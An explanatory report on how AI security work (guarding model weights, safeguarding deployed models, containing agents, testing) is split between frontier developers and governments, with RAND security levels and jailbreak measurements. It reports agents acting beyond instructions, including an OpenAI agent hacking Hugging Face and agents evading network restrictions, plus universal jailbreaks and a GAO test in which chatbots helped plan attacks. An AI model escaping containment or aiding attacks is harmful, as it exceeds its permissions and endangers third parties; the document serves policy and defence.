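# How AI security practice is divided between developers and governments, and how fast the gaps close

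## What AI security practice includes and how a lead is measured

AI security practice includes protecting advanced AI systems from theft, misuse and manipulation, testing what they can do, and containing them when they act outside their instructions. A few companies do most of this work. Governments have legal powers, intelligence on foreign attackers and secure facilities that the companies lack, but much less daily experience with the systems. Each side trails the other in some areas, and where a government trails, it may face attacks made with tools it has not yet learned to test.

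The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces useful output. The weights are in effect the finished product, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's knowledge. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can run or change the model, while the rest guard theirs. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put the research investment behind model weights in the billions of dollars and describe the weights as priority targets for foreign intelligence services.

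Developers use safeguards to keep a deployed model from helping with harmful requests. They train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Someone who steals the model's weights avoids the filters and monitoring, because these run on the developer's servers, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also defines agents as working with relatively little human intervention. This creates a distinct security problem, because an agent can act on somebody else's computer before anyone has looked at what it is doing. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), uses "control incident" for cases in which agents take significant real-world actions outside the user's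 intent. Its examples are agents that get around network restrictions, move sensitive data to systems where it does not belong, or exploit a software flaw to gain access.

### Four areas of practice

According to Gekker and colleagues, early AI security researchers studied inputs that fool an image classifier and training data poisoned by attackers, when models were small components doing bounded tasks inside larger programs. Gekker and colleagues now use the term more broadly, for most of what lies between cybersecurity and AI, from guarding model weights to containing agents that may be malicious. The work falls into four areas.

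One part of AI security practice is protecting model weights and research secrets. The secrets are the methods and code that would let a rival build a comparable model without stealing the existing one. Much of this work is ordinary information security made unusually strict, with fewer people given access, closer vetting of staff, and hardware that shields the weights even while the model is running. The attackers include states, and Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle state attacks alone.

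Another area is safeguarding models in use and containing agents. The risk can come from a user who wants harmful help or from the model itself, and developers address both by limiting and monitoring the running system. Containment means giving an agent narrow permissions, running it in an isolated environment, logging what it does and being able to stop it. Developers have already failed to contain an agent. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

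Companies and governments both test what models can do. A safety evaluation assesses a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and likely effects; in red teaming, people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. The results affect the rest of security practice, because a model that can help an amateur break into a power company needs stronger safeguards and better-guarded weights than one that cannot. Outside testers want pre-release access, meaning access before the public launch. They often want safeguards reduced as well, because otherwise they learn mainly what the model refuses to do.

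The last area is defending public systems that use AI or are attacked with it, such as those of tax offices, hospitals, water utilities and militaries. AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, and public bodies are adopting AI tools that may themselves be insecure. Checking such tools before use was not common in any sector when the World Economic Forum published its 2025 cybersecurity outlook. Gekker and colleagues cite its finding that 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them.

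### The public bodies and their jobs

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and researches safeguards. It says its access to unreleased models comes from close collaboration with the companies that develop them. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises public bodies and companies on defending their systems and helps them respond to serious attacks.

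The United States splits the work among more agencies. The testing centre for frontier models is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's current name, which replaced Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in autumn 2026. The change followed an order by President Trump that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISSI is the industry's main contact in government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

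The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026, under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, its director has also been responsible for using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks after civilian federal systems and can issue directives that bind the agencies running them.

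This division of labour is not settled. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the news site The Information reported in October 2026 a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and a White House official complained of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, which is hard to reconcile with CAISSI's own testing record.

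The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can require documents from them and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). None of the British or American bodies above has comparable statutory power over a developer's product.

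### What a lead consists of

A company or agency can "lead" in one of these areas in three different senses. In testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, for example, it may know how to do the work, meaning that its staff can design a sound test and interpret the result. It may do the work routinely, with enough people, computers and access to test every important model as it appears. Or it may have the power to make others run tests or open their models to testing. An organisation can have one of these without the others, as when a skilled team has no access to new models or a regulator has no laboratory.

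In the case of Mythos, an Anthropic model, technical knowledge, legal power and routine testing were split between Anthropic, the EU and the US. The EU took months to test Mythos following US export control orders, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. As the developer, Anthropic was best placed to know how to examine the model. The Commission has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, but in September it was still setting up its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In the US, CAISSI tested models routinely. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that the body, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced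 or removed. CAISI did this work under voluntary agreements with developers.

AFP gives no dates for the delay, and if most of it fell before August, the Commission could not yet enforce anything while it waited. But an EU official told AFP that the same thing could happen again. Legal power over a company evidently does not help much when another government controls the export of its products.

A government's formal powers can also differ from the power it exercises, and the American case shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Under the White House order, the testing provisions cannot be read as creating mandatory licensing, and developers choose whether to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained in comments carried by Breaking Defense (2026)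 that the NSA designates covered models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". By December, VandeHei was reporting that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, which he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". He names neither the models nor his sources for this. He also reports that the administration asked developers to pause work on breaking encryption and that it is unclear whether all of them did, so any hold the government has over developers may be weaker than "regime" suggests.

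### Level and lag

A lead can be measured by level, which is what each organisation can do at a given date, or by lag, which is the time by which one organisation trails another in the same area. If a developer first did something in March and an agency first did it the following March, the agency's lag is one year.

The gap between a developer and an agency can grow even when the time lag between them stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a developer checks each new model against a list of attack techniques and doubles the list every year, while an agency always has the developer's list from one year earlier. The agency stays one year behind, but the number of techniques missing from its list doubles every year.

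| Year | Developer's techniques | Agency's techniques | Difference in level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 year |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 3 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1 year |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 1 year |

The agency and the developer both double their lists every year, so the agency's lag stays the same and the developer's list is always twice as long. But the number of techniques the agency cannot check rises from 50 to 400. Someone who measured only the lag or the ratio would miss this increase.

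If the leader's level at time *t* is *f(t)* and the follower lags by a constant *k*, the follower's level is *f(t − k)* and the difference between them is *f(t) − f(t − k)*. When the leader improves by the same amount each year, that difference stays the same. It grows when the leader speeds up and shrinks when the leader slows down, even though the lag hasn't changed. Which measure to use depends on the question. The level of its defences matters to a hospital under attack by the newest models, while the lag is more useful to a minister who wants to know when the state will be able to do what a developer does today.

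Both measures are hard to apply. Levels are measured on rough scales. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 (safe from amateurs) to SL5 (safe from the most capable states), but these are ranks, so the steps between them may not be equal. A lag is the time between two dates, and the follower's date is unknown until the follower catches up. Until then, an observer can give only a minimum, which grows every day. The leader's date may be recorded only in a company's internal files. Even public dates can disagree, though the difference may be small compared with lags of months. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Commission's first formal requests to model providers to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

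### The limits of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about security inside frontier developers comes from the developers, who choose what to publish and have customers, investors and regulators to reassure. VandeHei says that these companies secure and police themselves.

Governments withhold information for other reasons. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and under the White House order even the developers receive the resulting assessments only "as appropriate". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director discussed the voluntary testing programme in August 2026 without naming the companies taking part. The Commission's spokesman told AFP that the AI Act had already forced providers to hand over information, but declined to give details.

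In December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that US developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies did not name the affected systems and saw no immediate and widespread threat. By VandeHei's account, the administration and the developers had been discussing the matter privately since the summer, so an outsider assessing the two sides in October would have missed one of their most important exchanges of the year.

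Few people see both, and some of them have a stake in the answer. Three employees of Irregular, a firm that sells red teaming and security assessments to developers and governments, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. In the paper, Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations could enlarge the firm's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of such influence. The paper's ranking of priorities also rests on the views of a small group, gathered through scoping interviews, a workshop with 14 participants and seven further experts' judgements of how hard each proposal would be to carry out. These views are good evidence of what well-placed people worry about, but much weaker evidence of how well any particular organisation performs.

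Researchers without inside access can work from public documents, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh did for 24 countries. Using information available up to the end of August 2026, they found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Their method measures what governments have announced, so it would give a low score to a country with a capable but secret programme and might give a high one to a country with a good strategy document but nobody to carry it out. Admissions against interest, such as a developer reporting its own agent's break-in or an official conceding that Brussels could again have to wait for a model, deserve more weight than other self-descriptions.

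## Protecting model weights and research secrets

Model weight protection has the most detailed public scale of the four areas of AI security practice, although outsiders have few measurements to compare against it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes who might steal a frontier model, how they could do it and what a developer would need in order to stop them. The research team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information security staff at frontier developers and six information security specialists from government.

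The team chose weights partly for their value and partly because they are easier to guard than most of what a developer owns. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is slower and easier to notice. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can keep the weights behind a restricted interface. The model's design is harder to protect because many more people need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it.

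### Attackers and their methods

RAND sorted attackers by skill, money and access into five classes, one for each security level (SL). SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations that those states treat as top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares one such operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

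The RAND team listed 38 methods of getting closer to the weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting an unpatched flaw. Others involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or breaking in with weapons. Spies can also reconstruct data from the electromagnetic signals computers give off. Tools for some of these attacks are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

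To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. They scored the chances from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. As a starting point, RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every class below the state hackers, so a company that worries only about criminals has little reason to prepare for those eight methods.

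The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and differed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public records cannot settle this, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

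### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists the attackers each level should stop and some of the measures RAND adds at that level.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures | Control of outside software suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Require multifactor login; limit and log access | Check a product's reputation before using it |
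| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Keep weights only on servers; track every copy; commission outside reviews | Review the supplier's own security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Let staff reach weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; add a second independent layer of defence | Keep an inventory of software; expect suppliers to match the developer's security |
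| SL4 | Leading state hackers in ordinary operations | Cap outgoing data in hardware; protect weights while chips are using them; build four independent layers | Run only approved programs with verified origins |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Cut the weights off from outside networks; match the protection of top secret material; build eight independent layers | Use only software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

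The last column shows how quickly the demands rise. Developers rely on a lot of code written by others, and an attacker who tampers with that code at its source can reach every company that installs it. At SL1, a developer checks that a product is reputable, which keeps out obvious fakes. At SL2, the developer also reviews the supplier's security, because a reputable supplier can still have weak security. By SL3, the developer keeps a list of its software and holds suppliers to its own standard, and RAND extends the scrutiny to hardware and even air conditioners.

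At SL4, the developer no longer relies on suppliers' assurances. Its machines run only approved programs, and every program must meet Level 3 of SLSA, an industry specification for checking where software came from and whether anyone has altered it. The SL5 rule is drastic for a modern company because leading developers' codebases contain up to billions of lines, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, far more than anyone could rewrite quickly. Thiergart and colleagues narrow the task by having developers rebuild only critical components whose suppliers pose an unacceptable risk.

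Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another, since an attacker needs only one route. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

Security also starts to interfere with research at SL3 and above. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer could not protect its weights without cutting the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

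### Where developers stand

No public audit establishes which security level any developer has reached. Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with frontier developers. In a May 2025 talk, she estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower.

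Thiergart had unusually good contacts inside the companies, but she did not give any individual developer's level or explain how she reached the estimate. Her group also exists to persuade developers to do more. By late 2026 the estimate was about a year and a half old. In that time, a developer could have moved up a level, or new staff and data centres could have created new gaps.

Even this estimate may have been generous. Thiergart mentioned in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so a developer that tolerated this practice failed a basic SL2 requirement.

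Published commitments are another source of evidence, though they show only what a company has promised. Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, criticised two of them. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The criticism applies to version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's. Either company could have had better security than it had promised.

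The evidence is clearer that nobody has reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues were still working towards it, with a target of 2028 or 2029, and they found that the AI chips on sale lacked some of the protections SL5 needs. Overall, the evidence suggests that a typical frontier developer was at about SL2 to SL3 in mid-2025. Progress since then is unknown.

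### Why ideas are harder to guard

A developer that protects its weights perfectly can still lose the methods used to create them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to these methods, which they call algorithmic insights.

Research secrets are valuable because they can greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improved methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of methods could match the victim's results with about an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. This rate is an average across many methods, so it doesn't show how much computing power any single secret would save.

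A good research insight is short, works in many systems and is simple to pass on, which makes it both valuable and easy to steal. Thiergart noted that an insight can amount to a few lines of code. A hardware cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of a terabyte file but would not stop an idea that fits in one email. Researchers also keep insights in code, documents, chat messages and their own heads, and may reveal them in a conference talk or on a screen that a visitor can see.

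Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to acquire research insights. Their experts judged that getting them through people, such as through careless conversation, was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Stealing weights is different, because states have methods that amateurs cannot attempt.

The extended scale again has five levels. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, which the RAND researchers think most frontier developers may already follow. At the third, a developer formally classifies its information, watches for insider threats and divides its networks. The top two levels can involve shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. From the second level up, the main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

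Whether strict compartments are worth having depends on how much they slow research. Scientists often improve a model by combining ideas from different teams, and compartments prevent them from seeing each other's work. Thiergart argued that compartments as strict as those in secret government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. The speed of progress strengthens her point, because protecting a secret that competitors would discover within a year may not justify rules that delay its owner by six months. But judging secrets one at a time understates what a state gains by stealing many at once.

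Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each developer choose its security levels, so a developer might aim for the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights. The two protections still depend on each other, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can work out some of the methods used to build it.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed plan for the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. Its technical track has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The plan's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. This shows that people with developer and government backgrounds helped shape the plan, though according to the document, being listed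 does not imply endorsement.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. Thiergart and colleagues built it as an addition to NIST's catalogue of security controls and included only measures that need years of preparation, so a complete standard would be much longer. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to automating AI research, because such models would be worth more inside the company than as a product.

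In one design, the developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in even more isolated parts of that network, called weight enclaves. Programs enter an enclave only after being tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the network.

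Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the limit is *B* bytes a second, stealing them takes at least *S*/*B* seconds. For example, if 500 staff each draw 200 bytes of text a second from a 2-terabyte model, the limit must be at least 100,000 bytes a second. At that limit, a thief who used the entire capacity unnoticed would need about 231 days to steal the model, or less if the weights were compressed first. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

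Six months is enough to change a rule or install software, but not to put up a building. The standard calls for windowless rooms with radio shielding, interlocking doors and separate treatment of the power supply, so that nobody outside can pick up signals. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Builders have to plan for much of this before construction starts.

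Chips take even longer to change. SL5 requires AI chips that deny the host computer access to their memory and encrypt the data sent between chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. A chip company has to include such features before it sends a design to the factory, so a developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale must wait for a later generation.

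Assembling a vetted staff also takes a long time. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and requires people in the most sensitive ones to be rechecked every 13 months. Only these people may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. A developer therefore needs a sizeable group of people who have passed the strictest checks to run even one site around the clock.

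Carrying out all 43 controls would still not guarantee SL5. Attackers can hide instructions or corrupted examples in training data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet detect a sophisticated attempt reliably. They forbid network links between enclaves at different sites, which could make it impossible to spread one training run across several data centres. They suggest synchronising the sites once a day by carrying encrypted storage devices between them, but call this idea speculative.

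### How much of SL5 needs the state

RAND judged in 2024 that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the same may be true of the top two levels for insights. The argument for state help usually rests on secure sites, vetting and counterintelligence, but it is much stronger for some of these than for others.

A company could build most of a secure site itself. The US government publishes specifications for the rooms where its agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues adapt them for AI data centres. They let a company's own chief security officer certify the site. They leave open whether self-certification would provide meaningful assurance, so the state may be more useful for inspecting these sites than for building them.

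Developers can get some security equipment but not all of it. They can buy commercial encryption devices, and the standard requires two in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The NSA certifies stronger devices, and the government has a programme of trusted chip factories, but only the government and its contractors can use either. A developer with a suitable government contract might gain access to both, so the barrier is legal permission more than technical skill.

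Governments have their clearest advantage in vetting staff. A company can give candidates a long questionnaire modelled on the government's own, search lawful private sources and interview referees, but it cannot search intelligence agencies' files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it monitors employees. Nevo proposes that federal agencies design a faster screening process for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

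Counterintelligence is equally hard to buy. A developer can hire former intelligence officers, and RAND expects security teams at SL4 to have experience with such adversaries. But former officers no longer see intelligence on which foreign agencies are trying to recruit whom, and sharing it with companies raises other problems. Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws and physical break-ins, because commercial testers cannot do everything a state can.

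State practice also has serious gaps. Classified networks let vetted people share secrets with one another, whereas a commercial AI model sends output to unvetted customers. If a million customers of the hypothetical 2-terabyte model, rather than 500 staff, each draw 200 bytes a second, the boundary has to let out 200 megabytes a second, and a thief using all of that capacity could remove the weights in less than three hours. A developer could spread its customers over many enclaves with lower limits, but each enclave would hold another copy of the weights to protect. Thiergart considered it an open question whether a developer could serve a model at all under SL5.

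Classified facilities are also poorly suited to training, which needs very large numbers of chips working together and researchers who change their code constantly. These facilities suit small, stable systems. Nevo finds that no existing facility or security plan would allow full use of a frontier model while also defending it against a determined state. The UK government hopes to adapt devices that control the flow of data between classified and less secure networks, but it lists this as a research topic, and one of the problems to solve is how to preserve performance.

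The state's way of managing staff would also clash with how developers work. Thiergart considered US security clearances too slow for the industry and doubted that leading engineers would move to remote sites. She informally estimated that a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens and that companies could not replace them. Even where state methods fit, they do not guarantee safety, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

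### Two government routes

Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a two- to three-year national sprint intended to combine the strengths of both sides. The White House would coordinate it across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others. Agencies would help developers audit and harden their software, pay for research on secure chips and map the suppliers of AI hardware. The aim is to have SL5 available in case the country needs it, without forcing developers to adopt it immediately.

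The sprint would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train large ones. These sites would test the technology and give the government somewhere to move a model that turned out to be dangerous. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

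The pilot sites are a sensible way to learn because they avoid the hardest engineering problem. They would do less to protect the first models moved into them after training, because those models would already have spent months on less secure machines, where a capable state may have copied them. Only the full-scale sites would close that gap, and they depend on money and cooperation that the essay can propose but not guarantee.

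Britain began with a smaller step when the government published *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, on 29 January. Officials asked companies and researchers how they protect weights and which new technologies might help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had already set up a joint research programme on the subject. They listed eight possible research areas, including secure chips and better monitoring of the links between them, and planned to use the replies to shape pilot projects.

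The call closed on 28 February. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, replied the day before, but no official summary of responses and no pilot results appear to have followed. The UK government's page for the call still showed no update in May. In October, ministers announced other AI security measures. These included using frontier models to find flaws in government systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and another £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Neither report mentions the infrastructure programme.

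The programme may well be continuing in private, since officials said only that they "may" publish a summary. The call does show that in January 2026 the British government, which claimed extensive expertise in high-security computing, was still asking industry what would work for AI.

### Who leads at each level

The knowledge needed for SL1 and SL2 is widely available, some of it in government guidance. RAND's benchmarks draw on CISA's guidance from SL1 upwards and on NIST's from SL2. Developers lead in practice because they hold the weights and run the defences. They probably lead at SL3 too, where the work is mostly redesigning their own systems so that staff can use a model without copying it. Thiergart's estimate suggests that many developers had not finished that work in 2025.

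At SL4, the lead is split between developers and chip companies, which understand the machines, and intelligence agencies, which know far more about the attackers. A few developers may have started work on it, but there is no public evidence that any has completed it.

At SL5, governments are ahead of developers in vetting, counterintelligence and certified equipment, and have long experience of compartmentalizing secrets, but developers know more about training and running the models that need protecting. Neither has shown that it can train and run frontier models while protecting them at that level. Government practices will not protect a frontier model until someone adapts them to large training runs and a workforce that includes many foreign nationals.

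## Safeguarding models in use and containing agents

Developers rely on safeguards against customers who misuse models through ordinary accounts, because even strong protection for model weights doesn't prevent such misuse. They have used these safeguards on public chatbots for years, but containing agents is newer work. In 2026, several developers disclosed that agents being tested in their own or their contractors' systems had reached other people's computers.

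### How developers protect a deployed model

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so a user who defeats one still faces the others. They start by training the model itself, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, for example, teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around this training. Developers therefore add filters, which are usually separate AI models that read the conversation as it happens. These filters can stop a harmful request before the main model answers, or block the answer before the user sees it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, safeguards against biological misuse improved after several companies added such filters, strengthened their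 safety training and fixed newly found weaknesses faster.

Monitoring accounts can reveal misuse that isn't apparent in a single conversation. A question about laboratory equipment may seem innocent on its own but suspicious alongside the same user's previous fifty questions. A developer that finds a worrying pattern can ban the account. Some developers also pay outsiders to report ways around their safeguards.

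A security engineer who wants to fix a flaw may ask the same question as someone who wants to exploit it. A developer can offer a less restricted version of its model to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can also sort users more crudely, by type of account. SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told US auditors that it does this and considers paid American accounts less risky than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Under either approach, an attacker can try to pass as a trusted user.

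This work developed inside companies largely because they see the traffic. Every request passes through servers that the developer controls, so its staff can notice a new trick spreading, adjust a filter and check whether the change worked. An outside agency normally sees only the requests it sends itself. In March 2026, NIST (2026) was still collecting current practices and open questions on monitoring deployed systems, after three workshops and a literature review the year before.

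Because companies can see users' conversations, they also have to make decisions about public safety. OpenAI staff flagged a ChatGPT user for conversations linked to potential violence, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25 in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. This account comes from a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reposted as beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. The monitoring worked, but without an alert the police could not use what it found. Nobody can know whether an alert would have prevented the attack.

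### How long safeguards hold

The most careful public measurements come from UK AISI, whose testers pose as attackers with the developers' cooperation. They look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer many different kinds of forbidden request. To count, a method must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

UK AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method. The widely repeated figure of a 40-fold improvement comes from the ratio of these two times.

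The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, describes this as progress "between model generations". UK AISI's evidence is narrower, because two systems are too few to establish a trend and UK AISI does not name the models or say whether they came from the same developer. The two times also measure different kinds of work, since the first expert could use an existing method and the second had to invent one. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker might again need only minutes, until the developer blocked the method, so the speed of repair matters as well as the strength of the original defence.

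Protection also varied by subject. Xander Davies of UK AISI said jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as with stolen weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies to repair them.

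More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack and found that the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Even so, it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

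A safeguard that eventually fails can still deter people with little skill or patience. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to break one than its experts did. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can also delay the spread of a dangerous ability until cheaper models acquire it, which gives hospitals, power companies and others time to prepare.

### A test the developers did not know about

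The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. Its investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid.

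GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four chatbots tested produced detailed information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. It does not identify which chatbot gave which answers. Safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing requests or removing information, but investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators then checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

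GAO called the plans largely viable, though they contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match the intended event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The investigators put the plans together using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers.

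The safeguards often worked on individual requests. GAO's Kevin Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By the company's count, about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third suggestions of something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

Both can be true because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their odds further. A developer can counter this by suspending the account early. In GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, but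 the auditors could not tell whether these deletions were safety measures or errors.

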